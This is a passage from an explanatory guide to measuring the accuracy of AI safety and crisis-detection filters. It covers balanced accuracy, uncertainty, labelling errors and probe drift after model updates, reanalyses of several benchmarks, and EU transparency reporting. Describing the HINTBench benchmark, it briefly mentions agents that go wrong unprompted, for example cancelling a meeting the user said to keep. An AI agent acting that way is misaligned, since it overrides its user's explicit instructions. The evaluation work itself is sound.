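Filter A from the previous section flags 10,900 of a million messages a day, of which 910 are harmful, and passes 989,100, of which 90 are harmful. If reviewers label one in ten of the flagged messages and one in a hundred of the passed ones, they will find on average 91 harmful messages among the flagged and 0.9 among the passed. Sensitivity calculated from these raw counts is 91 / 91.9, or 99%, which is too high because flagged messages were sampled at ten times the rate of passed ones. *Reweighting* corrects this by multiplying each count by the inverse of its sampling rate, 10 for flagged messages and 100 for passed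 ones. The estimate becomes 910 / (910 + 90), which is the true 91%.

That is the average over many samples, but a single sample can be far off. About 41% of the time, reviewers would find no harmful messages among the 9,891 passed messages they read, and the estimate would be 100%. If they found one, the estimate would be 90%, and if they found two, 82%. Reading more of the messages that scored just below the cut-off would probably help, since misses tend to cluster there, but each band of scores would then need its own weight.

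### Easier and harder examples

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless messages in the test set, but it can change with the kinds of message in each class. If a tester doubles the number of harmless messages by drawing more from the same source, plain accuracy moves toward specificity, while balanced accuracy stays the same apart from chance. *ImDrug* states the condition for its own balanced scores: the examples in each class must come from a fixed distribution. A change in the kind of message within a class breaks that condition.

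Le Folgoc and colleagues make the same distinction between choosing cases by their label and choosing them by their features. A hospital that collects equal numbers of healthy and ill patients has changed only the prevalence. Le Folgoc and colleagues warn that doctors may also discard trivial or ambiguous cases while assembling the set. Doing so can change both error rates as well.

Suppose a filter catches 98% of explicit suicidal messages and 60% of coded ones. Its sensitivity is 94% on a test set where nine in ten positives are explicit, but 79% on one where half are. Specificity also depends on the mix of messages. If the filter correctly passes 99.9% of ordinary messages but only 90% of harmless ones that resemble a crisis, such as song lyrics or jokes about dying of boredom, its specificity is 99.8% when these look-alikes make up 1% of live harmless messages. On a test set where they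 make up half, it is about 95%. The filter would raise about 2,000 false alarms per million harmless messages in live use, but the test result would imply about 50,000.

Testers who know roughly how common each kind of message is in live traffic can measure the filter on each kind and then weight the results by those frequencies. If they don't know, they can at least publish the results for each kind separately.

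Results for a filter for suicide-related chatbot replies show how much measured performance can depend on the test set. Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Quebec, released an early version of the filter in July with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools. The filter screens a chatbot's replies one at a time, so a positive is a reply that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it, not a message from someone in crisis. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out from training, but a recall of about 0.89 on a smaller, handcrafted set of indirect and coded cases.

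Even allowing for rounding, an F1 of 0.99 requires recall of at least 97%. The filter therefore went from missing at most 3% of dangerous replies to missing about 11%. If specificity stayed the same, balanced accuracy fell by at least about four points.

Neither result predicts how well the filter will work in live use. Synthetic examples held out from training are likely to share the patterns of the model that wrote the training data, which makes them easy, while the handcrafted cases are deliberately hard. ROOST lists real chatbot output among the things the developers still have to work on. Live performance also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate on ordinary replies. If half of the 1,200 examples were dangerous and the filter had 99% precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 9% of its flags would be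 correct if one live reply in a thousand were dangerous.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its deliberately hard tests of ChatGPT's replies around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Such a test set is hardest on the models whose failures went into it. In the extreme case, a filter scores 0% on a set made up only of its own mistakes, while an equally good filter with unrelated mistakes does well.

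This makes it risky to read an improvement on a hard test as an improvement in use. OpenAI published figures for both after its October 2025 update. On the test for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compliance with its guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by about 89%. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, failures fell by 94% on the test and about 80% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the falls were similar, at 61% and 65%. The selection of test cases is one plausible reason for the two larger gaps, although the developers may also have tuned the model on similar cases.

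Testers can also try to make artificial conversations more realistic. For a report in August 2026, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis, using anonymised insights from OpenAI and Anthropic about real chats. This helps with the wording and content of the examples, but the testers still decide how many of each kind to include.

### The standard error of balanced accuracy

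Even a well-chosen test set is only a sample, and another set from the same source would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this difference from the true value. Sensitivity and specificity come from separate messages, so their chance errors are independent and their variances add:

standard error of balanced accuracy = ½ × √(variance of sensitivity + variance of specificity)

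The variance of sensitivity is sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of positives, and the variance of specificity is specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of negatives.

Suppose a filter catches 36 of 40 harmful messages and passes 960 of 1,000 harmless ones. Sensitivity is 0.90, with a variance of 0.09 / 40 = 0.00225. Specificity is 0.96, with a variance of 0.0384 / 1,000 = 0.0000384. The standard error of balanced accuracy is half the square root of the sum of the two variances, or 0.024. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so balanced accuracy is 93.0% ± 4.7 points. Plain accuracy on the same messages is 95.8% ± 1.2 points.

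Plain accuracy looks more certain because it is mostly a measurement of specificity, for which there are 1,000 messages. The 40 positives contribute 98% of the variance in balanced accuracy. Doubling the number of negatives would leave the interval at ±4.7 points, whereas doubling the positives would narrow it to ±3.3. A report that says only "tested on 1,040 messages" hides the number that matters most. (On the scale of Youden's J, the interval is ±9.4 points.)

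The formula works badly with few positives or very high scores. If the filter had caught all 40 harmful messages, the formula would give an estimated variance of zero for its sensitivity, even though the filter could still miss other harmful messages.

K. H. Brodersen and colleagues offered a remedy in the 2010 paper that scikit-learn cites for balanced accuracy. They calculate a *posterior distribution*, which shows how plausible each possible value of a score is once the test results are in. The calculation starts by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the test, the distribution of sensitivity is

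Beta(true positives + 1, false negatives + 1)

The beta distribution is a standard family of curves for an unknown proportion. Specificity has its own curve, Beta(true negatives + 1, false positives + 1). This curve and the one for sensitivity together give the distribution of their mean, which is the balanced accuracy. A computer can draw a value from each curve, average the pair, and repeat this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

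For the filter with 40 positives, the curves are Beta(37, 5) and Beta(961, 41), and balanced accuracy has a 95% chance of lying between about 86% and 96%. The simple formula gave 88% to 98%. The posterior interval extends lower because four misses in 40 are fairly consistent with a sensitivity of 77%, but not with one of 99%.

Tötsch and Hoffmann used the same kind of curve to check 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, whose test sets had 8 to 350 samples. Only one had been published with any statement of uncertainty. The 95% intervals for sensitivity and specificity were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. One classifier had about a 15% chance of being worse than guessing.

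One of the 24 assesses whether a sample of cocaine is of high purity, which prosecutors in some countries may treat as evidence of intent to sell. It recognised all 26 high-purity samples and six of the eight low-purity ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The interval is 89% to almost 100% for sensitivity and 43% to 95% for specificity. A judge told only that the specificity is 75% might trust the test more than one told that it is somewhere between 43% and 95%.

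### How many positives a test needs

Tötsch and Hoffmann give a rule of thumb for planning. The full width of a 95% interval for a proportion is at most about 2 / √n, so a tester who wants a given width needs up to

n = 4 / width²

examples of the class in question. This is the worst case, where the true proportion is 50%. If the tester expects a sensitivity near 90%, the standard-error formula gives a smaller number. The table shows both, along with the number of random live messages that people would have to label to find the smaller number of positives at a prevalence of 0.05%. The intervals for balanced accuracy assume so many negatives that specificity adds almost no uncertainty.

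| Interval for sensitivity | Interval for balanced accuracy | Positives needed, worst case | Positives needed at 90% sensitivity | Live messages to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | ±5 points | 100 | 35 | 70,000 |
| ±5 points | ±2.5 points | 400 | 139 | 278,000 |
| ±2 points | ±1 point | 2,500 | 865 | 1.7 million |
| ±1 point | ±0.5 points | 10,000 | 3,458 | 6.9 million |

Published scores often have more decimal places than the size of the test set justifies. Tötsch and Hoffmann calculate that reporting a percentage to one decimal place requires several million examples.

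When negatives are plentiful, balanced accuracy is half as uncertain as sensitivity, but only because it halves every change in sensitivity. The interval for sensitivity is more useful to an operator worried about missed crises, and it is ±9.3 points in the example with 40 positives.

The number of harmless messages in the test set matters little for estimating balanced accuracy but a great deal for estimating the daily count of false alarms. With 1,000 harmless messages and a specificity of 96%, the interval is ±1.2 points, which means 28,000 to 52,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Even if a filter raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless messages, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, its precision could then be anything from 23% to 100%.

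All these intervals assume that each message is an independent draw. But messages from the same person resemble each other, as do examples that a model writes from the same prompt. The usual correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of messages per person and *r* is the correlation between the filter's results on two messages from the same person. If the 40 harmful messages came from eight people, five each, and *r* were 0.5, they would carry as much information as about 13 independent messages. The interval for balanced accuracy would grow from ±4.7 to about ±8 points.

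In *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn that sampling error "can easily eclipse" the difference between two filters, and that estimates for a rare class are the least certain even when the whole test set is large. Suppose the first filter catches 36 of the 40 harmful messages and a rival catches 34 of the same 40. Only the messages on which the two filters disagree help show which is more sensitive. Say the first filter alone caught five and the rival alone caught three. If the filters were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would happen about 73% of the time, so the test gives almost no reason to prefer either.

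Larger test sets make it easier to tell which classifier is better. Tötsch and Hoffmann examined an image-classification contest with about 15,000 test images and found a 93% chance that the winning entry really was the best, but the order from fourth place down was doubtful.

### What labelling errors do

The standard error covers only the luck of the draw. Wrong labels can do more damage, and collecting more messages doesn't reduce it.

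Wrong labels lowered filter A's scores in the previous section, and they also lower the scores of a perfect filter. Suppose 0.5% of messages are harmful and the labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. In 200,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful and another 995 are wrongly labelled harmful. The filter flags only the 1,000, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,995, or about 50%. Its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is about 75%, while its plain accuracy is still 99.5%.

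The labellers were right about 99.5% of the messages, but a reader who saw these scores would conclude that the filter misses half of all crises.

Splitting the set evenly afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because if the tester draws 500 messages from the 1,995 labelled harmful, about half of them will still be harmless. It does help to have a second reader check every message labelled harmful, which means rereading 1,995 messages instead of 200,000. If the second reader also mislabels 0.5% of harmless messages, independently of the first, about five wrong labels remain and the perfect filter's measured sensitivity rises to 99.5%. In practice, both readers may mislabel the same ambiguous messages, so more wrong labels may remain.

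Some testers recheck only the messages on which the filter and the label disagree. This biases the result in the filter's favour, because any mistake the filter and the labeller share is still counted as a correct decision. Rechecking a random sample of the messages on which they agree shows how common such mistakes are.

Labelling errors in the other direction can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter catches 800 of 1,000 harmful messages, and the labellers overlook 100 of the 200 it missed, perhaps because those messages use slang that neither the filter nor the labellers recognise. Only 900 messages are then labelled harmful, so measured sensitivity is 89% instead of 80%.

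Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a reply is a different task from deciding whether a message signals a crisis, so these figures don't give an error rate for crisis labels. Still, such disagreement is a reason to have several experts label the same messages and to report how the filter's scores change depending on whose labels are used.

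### Cut-offs that drift after an update

A test result can also go out of date even if the filter doesn't change. Some filters are *probes*, small classifiers whose input is the internal activity of a language model as it processes a message. They need little extra computation because the language model is running anyway, but their input changes when a company updates the language model.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later public version, kept the probe and cut-off unchanged, and ran the same prompts again. They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 updates.

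The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update from the basic version of the model Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks the prompts, barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross a fixed cut-off.

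In that case, balanced accuracy rose from about 69% to 82% because sensitivity rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, even though false alarms became 15 times as common. An operator who tracked only balanced accuracy would have taken the update for an improvement. For a team of reviewers, the update would mean about 151,000 false alarms per million harmless messages instead of 10,000.

The one drop came in an update between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B. False alarms almost disappeared, but sensitivity fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and balanced accuracy from about 86% to 68%. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. People reading the flags could easily mistake the decrease in their number for an improvement.

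The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but in only two of the other nine. The first nine were mostly updates from a basic model to an instruction-following one, while the others were mostly updates between instruction-following versions. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differ in how the model received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Strict cut-offs also seem more fragile, since the rate doubled in only five of the 18 comparisons when the target was 5% false alarms instead of 1%.

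The experiments used fairly small public models, and they concern filters that read another model's internal activity. Changes to the chatbot won't cause drift in a separate filter that reads only the text of a message, though upgrades to the filter itself can.

The false-alarm rate is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated models and set new cut-offs that flagged 1% of the prompts. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. Resetting the cut-offs doesn't guarantee the old sensitivity, however. In the worst case above, sensitivity after the repair was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. To detect a loss like that, an operator also has to keep a set of labelled harmful messages and rerun it after every update.

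## Reading published results for filters of harmful content

Papers on safety filters usually report two or three scores and omit at least one that an operator needs. A reader who knows how many harmful and harmless examples the test contained can often calculate the missing scores, which sometimes change how the filters rank.

### A reading procedure

1. Find the number of positives and negatives in the test set. The training data may have a different mix, and some papers treat the harmless class as the positive one.
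2. Calculate two baselines. Flagging nothing gives a plain accuracy of 1 − prevalence and an F1 of zero. Flagging everything gives a plain accuracy equal to the prevalence and an F1 of 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence). Both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.
3. Recover sensitivity or specificity if the paper leaves it out.
4. Average the two rates to get balanced accuracy.
5. Choose a live prevalence, write it down, and calculate precision, misses and false alarms at that prevalence, using Bayes' rule for precision.

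The formula for the third step depends on what the paper gives:

| Published figures | What they yield |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, sensitivity, prevalence | specificity = (accuracy − prevalence × sensitivity) / (1 − prevalence) |
| F1, sensitivity, prevalence | false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (2 × sensitivity / F1 − sensitivity − 1) |
| Accuracy, F1, size of the test set | true positives = F1 × number of errors / (2 × (1 − F1)) |
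| Accuracy, precision, sensitivity | prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × sensitivity + sensitivity / precision) |
| Precision, sensitivity, false positive rate | prevalence / (1 − prevalence) = precision / (1 − precision) × false positive rate / sensitivity |

The last two rows help check whether a paper's class counts match its results. Rounding makes the results of all these formulas less precise. If 1% of the test set is harmful and the paper rounds accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, a sensitivity calculated from accuracy and specificity can be off by five percentage points.

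### A test set that is mostly harmful

In live traffic, a filter that flags nothing has high plain accuracy, but on some benchmarks a filter that flags everything does. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools. The unsafe agents in these records go wrong without anyone attacking them, for example by cancelling a meeting after the user has told them not to.

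The main test set has 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones. A filter that flags every record would therefore score 74.6% on plain accuracy and 0.85 on F1. None of the six specialised filters in the study reaches either score.

Wang and colleagues also tested thirteen general-purpose language models. The table shows eight of these, three of the specialised filters and the flag-everything baseline. The study's detailed tables omit the two rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and ShieldAgent, but both can be calculated from accuracy and F1. DeepSeek-V3.2 has an accuracy of 77.99% on 536 records, so it made 118 errors. With an F1 of 85.71%, that means it had 354 true positives out of 400 positive records. The other 64 correct answers must be true negatives, out of 136 negative records.

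| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% | 84.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5 | 78.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 88.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.0% | 69.9% | 78.9% | 75.9% | 76.8% |
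| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 59.6% | 78.9% | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.5% | 47.1% | 78.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 74.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 7.4% | 73.3% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 91.5% | 14.0% | 71.8% | 52.7% | 53.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% | 97.8% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 65.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.5 tie on plain accuracy, but their balanced accuracies span almost ten points. Balanced accuracy also reverses the plain-accuracy ranking of the three specialised filters. That reversal means little, because all three score close to chance and the 95% interval for ShieldAgent is about four points either way. Plain accuracy puts AgentDoG-Qwen-7B 23 points ahead of Qwen3-8B, a gap far too large to be chance, although AgentDoG-Qwen-7B flags nearly every record, safe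 or not.

The last column comes from the study's own check. Wang and colleagues drew 136 of the unsafe records at random, scored every filter on an even split of safe and unsafe records, and averaged the results of five such draws. They report that the rankings stayed largely the same and that Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained on top. In their figures, though, GLM-5 moves ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5 drops from a tie with Claude Opus 4.6 to almost nine points behind it. They also found that the specialised filters stayed near chance.

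The last column is within about a point of balanced accuracy on the full set, as it should be, so the rebalancing was unnecessary. It also added noise by discarding two-thirds of the unsafe records in each draw.

A change in class mix can also make a task look harder than it is. In a second test, Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe record off just after the first risky action and mixed these fragments with an equal number of safe records. GPT-5.5's plain accuracy fell from 78.9% to 66.0%, while its balanced accuracy fell half as much, from 72.5% to 66.0%.

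If 1% of an operator's 10,000 agent records were unsafe, Kimi-K2.5 would catch 83 of the 100 unsafe records and raise about 1,530 false alarms. Qwen3-8B would catch 34 or 35 and raise about 220 false alarms. Qwen3-8B's plain accuracy would be 97%, compared with 85% for Kimi-K2.5, even though Qwen3-8B scored 33 points lower on the benchmark. Kimi-K2.5 is still the better choice for anyone willing to check about 27 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe record it catches.

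Two features of the study limit these projections. It kept only records on which all three annotators agreed, so it leaves out borderline cases, which are probably harder. It also gave the general-purpose models definitions of the five kinds of failure and told them to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, while the specialised filters ran with their own standard prompts. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in instructions.

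### Why papers report F1

F1 can be computed from yes-or-no answers, which are all that many commercial filters provide. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters and reported sensitivity, the false positive rate and F1. They left out the area under the precision-recall curve because services such as Azure Content Safety return no usable score. They add that a language model's token probabilities may not be calibrated, but this is a weaker reason because the area depends only on how a filter ranks the examples. They also chose these measures because earlier papers on filters report them.

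F1 also exposes a filter that flags nothing, since that filter scores zero however rare harmful messages are. But a filter that blocks everything can get a high F1, and on HINTBench it scores 0.85. This is a counterexample to *TRACE*, in which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", arguing that a high value means a filter blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass.

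F1 ignores true negatives and includes false alarms as a raw count, so the weight of false alarms depends on how many harmless messages the test contains. In terms of the rates,

F1 = 2 × prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × (1 + sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The next table applies this to a filter with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Prevalence | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Balanced accuracy of the filter |
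|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.925 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.925 |

An F1 of 0.86 could therefore come from a good filter on a test with 20% harmful messages, or from a filter that flags everything on a test with 75%. The fall in F1 at low prevalence is informative, because most of this filter's flags would be wrong there. But a reader can't tell from F1 alone whether a low value comes from the filter or from the mix of messages.

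Like the two accuracy scores, F1 gives misses a weight relative to false alarms. For small changes, one extra miss lowers F1 by the same amount as (2 / F1) − 1 extra false alarms. That is about 1.2 false alarms when F1 is 0.92 and about 6.7 when it is 0.26. So for a strong filter on an evenly split test set, F1 makes nearly the same trade-off as plain accuracy. The weight does not depend on how much harm a miss does.

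On one part of the TRACE benchmark, ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard have almost the same F1, 59.0% and 59.6%. But Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma's false alarm rate is much higher than its miss rate, while the reverse is true of WildGuard.

### Evenly split test sets

When half the examples are harmful, the false positive rate follows from F1 and sensitivity alone:

false positive rate = 2 × sensitivity / F1 − sensitivity − 1

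For their benchmark, Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance and education. They had language models write requests that break each rule, and paired these with safe requests on the same topics. The table applies the formula to some of the results for law.

| Filter | F1 | Sensitivity | Implied false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
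|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 80.2% | 74.3% | 11% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 76.4% | 63.8% | 3% | 80% |
| LLM Guard | 71.0% | 55.7% | 1% | 77% |
| Flags everything | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 62.2% | 86.6% | 92% | 47% |
| Aegis Defensive | 52.1% | 36.2% | 3% | 67% |

The top five filters for law rank in the same order on F1 and balanced accuracy. LlamaGuard 2 has the highest sensitivity and comes sixth on F1, but it flags about 92% of the safe requests and does slightly worse than guessing. Aegis Defensive scores ten points lower on F1 but comes sixth on balanced accuracy. Only four of the 19 filters score higher on F1 than a filter that flags every request.

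Kang and colleagues also conclude that filters have a "conservative bias", meaning that they tolerate misses to avoid false alarms. They base this on precision being higher than sensitivity, with averages of 70% and 48% for social media. That comparison depends on the even split between harmful and safe content. A single filter with those two figures would wrongly flag about 20% of safe content. If 1% of live posts were harmful, its precision would be about 2%, far below its sensitivity, and the same comparison would no longer suggest that it avoids false alarms. Such a filter does miss a larger share of harmful posts (52%) than the share of safe posts it wrongly flags (about 20%).

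Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, compared seven small classifiers that run on a user's own hardware. They used a nearly even split of 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts so that class imbalance would not make accuracy misleading. Recomputing their results as balanced accuracy leaves the ranking of all seven unchanged. The best classifier scores 95.4% on both measures, and the weakest has a plain accuracy of 91.2% and a balanced accuracy of 91.3%.

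Ahmed and colleagues report a test set of 2,568 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, which makes it 56% harmful. But the published accuracy, precision and sensitivity fit a test set that is about 51% harmful, the same share as in the whole collection. One possible explanation is that the scores come from a random split of the whole collection. The classifiers would then have trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, whereas the paper describes a test on sources left out of training.

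The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different collections. The harmless ones are from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones are mostly from people trying to provoke a model. A classifier could partly learn to tell the collections apart by style, which is harder with the paired requests of Kang and colleagues.

The best classifier in the comparison has an implied false positive rate of about 5%. If 0.1% of live messages are harmful, it would raise about 51,000 false alarms per million messages, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

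Ahmed and colleagues also rank filters by their own "efficiency score", which divides sensitivity, in percent, by the base-2 logarithm of the response time in milliseconds plus one. False alarms do not affect the score, so a program that flagged every message in one millisecond would score 100, while the best classifier scores 16.8.

### Comparing F1 between tests

Papers often compare F1 across tasks to see which is hardest. TRACE covers user prompts, the reasoning traces a model writes before it answers, and final responses. Across 18 filters, Wu and colleagues found a mean F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning traces. They conclude that reasoning traces are the hardest to judge, and 14 of the 18 filters score in the same order as these means.

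But the three sets have different shares of unsafe text. TRACE's statistics give 57% for the prompts, 46% for the reasoning traces and 45% for the responses. The figure for prompts doesn't fit the results. The filter PolyGuard-8B (unrelated to the benchmark of nearly the same name) has a precision of 91.93%, a sensitivity of 90.42% and a false positive rate of 9.11% on prompts, which imply that 53% were unsafe. Perhaps the scoring counted each prompt once for every response to it.

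Even if 53% of the prompts are harmful, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 70% on prompts and 63% on reasoning traces. Its F1 would drop by nearly seven points with no change in difficulty, while the actual averages drop by nine.

For YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best filter on reasoning traces, the available figures are enough to separate the effect of the share of unsafe text from that of the filter's error rates. Its F1 is 88.3% on prompts, 86.1% on responses and 84.3% on traces. If the responses had the same share of unsafe text as the prompts and the filter's error rates stayed the same, its F1 on responses would be 88.4%, which removes the gap with prompts. On traces it would be 86.3%, which halves the gap. Traces are still harder than responses for this filter, with a balanced accuracy of 85.3% on traces and 87.3% on responses. Those two sets have almost the same share of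 unsafe text, so it explains little of the difference between them.

The labels may also favor some filters. Three language models voted on whether each text was unsafe, and people reviewed only texts for which the models could not quote supporting evidence. One of the three models is from the Qwen family, as are the models underlying YuFeng-XGuard and PolyGuard. If related models make similar mistakes, the labels would overstate these two filters' accuracy.

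### Natural or balanced training data

The class mix also matters in training, and the choice of score can determine which filter looks better. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) adapted Meta's filter Llama-Guard-3-8B to the way people write in Taiwan. The original filter missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in the test set, many of them in local slang or phrased as innocent questions. It also wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 safe prompts, so its balanced accuracy was 77%.

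Chu and colleagues trained one version on data with 7.18% unsafe prompts, which they regard as the natural rate, and two versions on roughly even splits. The test set is 20% unsafe, so a filter that flags nothing would score 80% on plain accuracy. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Training data | Training examples | Misses (of 133) | False alarms (of 532) | F1 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
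|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 16,267 | 8 | 1 | 0.965 | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Balanced, with generated prompts | 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Balanced, without generated prompts | 1,078 | 3 | 9 | 0.956 | 98.2% | 98.0% |

F1 and plain accuracy both rank the natural mix first, and balanced accuracy reverses the whole ranking. The top and bottom versions differ by five misses and eight false alarms. The difference in false alarms is probably not due to chance, but the difference in misses could be.

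Chu and colleagues prefer the natural mix because, in their experience of running filters, false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. Whether that is the right choice depends on the share of live prompts that are unsafe. On the test set, the bottom version raises 1.6 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe prompt it catches. At the same rates, it would raise about five if 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, and 400 if 0.1% were.

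The experiment doesn't show that the class mix caused the difference. The version with the natural mix trained on about seven times as many examples as the version with the larger balanced set, and nearly all of the additional examples were safe. It may raise fewer false alarms because its training data included many more kinds of safe prompt. A fair test would keep the number of examples fixed and vary only the mix.

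The 7.18% share of unsafe prompts is close to the rate in ToxicChat, an earlier collection of conversations, but it results from how Chu and colleagues assembled their data and doesn't measure chatbot traffic in Taiwan. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, a language model wrote 633, and 621 are titles of posts on a gossip forum. The other 48 came from an actual Taiwanese chatbot and make up 0.23% of its 21,012 distinct prompts. The chatbot's true share could be higher, because people labelled only the 930 prompts that automatic scoring selected.

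At a prevalence of 0.23%, about 53% of the flags from the natural-mix version would be correct, compared with 99% in the test. The 53% figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Across the 95% interval for the false positive rate, the share of correct flags ranges from 17% to 98%.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

Social networks and other online platforms run similar filters on their users' posts, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act requires them to publish results. According to the European Commission, their transparency reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Reports are due at least once a year, and twice a year for very large platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*.

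The reports now follow common templates set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists what platforms must enter, including the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, accuracy indicators for the automated tools, and the number of decisions reversed after complaints. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for instance, comes with one data file for automated moderation and another for appeals. The European Commission points out that readers can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. Accuracy is harder to compare, because the figures are comparable only if platforms define the numerator and denominator the same way.

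A platform can easily calculate an error rate from appeals, since it already records how often it restores posts. Suppose its filter removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 1,000. The error rate is 1% if the platform divides by all removals and 25% if it divides by appeals. Neither figure measures the share of removals that were mistakes, because many users never appeal. If 10% of the 96,000 removals that users didn't appeal were also mistakes, the true error rate would be 10.6%.

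Even a correct figure for wrongful removals would give only the filter's precision. To calculate sensitivity or balanced accuracy, a reader would also need the number of harmful posts that the filter missed.

Experts raised this problem before the law existed. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a 2019 report that Facebook commissioned from independent specialists. They asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, and warned that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook gave a non-committal answer, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. According to the DSA Observatory, Facebook was already using them internally.

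A platform can handle ambiguous posts by having several people label each one. To make the reading procedure possible, it would need to label random samples of both removed and passed posts and publish the four weighted counts with the number of posts in each sample.

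## Reading published results for filters that detect mental health crises

Published tests of crisis filters rarely use real messages, because real ones are confidential and crises are uncommon. Developers usually write the test messages themselves or have a language model do it, so they decide how many are crises. Half of the messages were crises in a test by the health technology company Verily, compared with 3.7% in a test of a filter called MindGuard. A plain accuracy of 96% would be very good on Verily's test, but on MindGuard's it would be slightly worse than the 96.3% a filter would get by flagging nothing.

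### Verily's test on simulated messages

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares Verily's own crisis filter with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Verily's filter is a large language model given a detailed prompt to decide whether a message signals a crisis and, if so, which kind.

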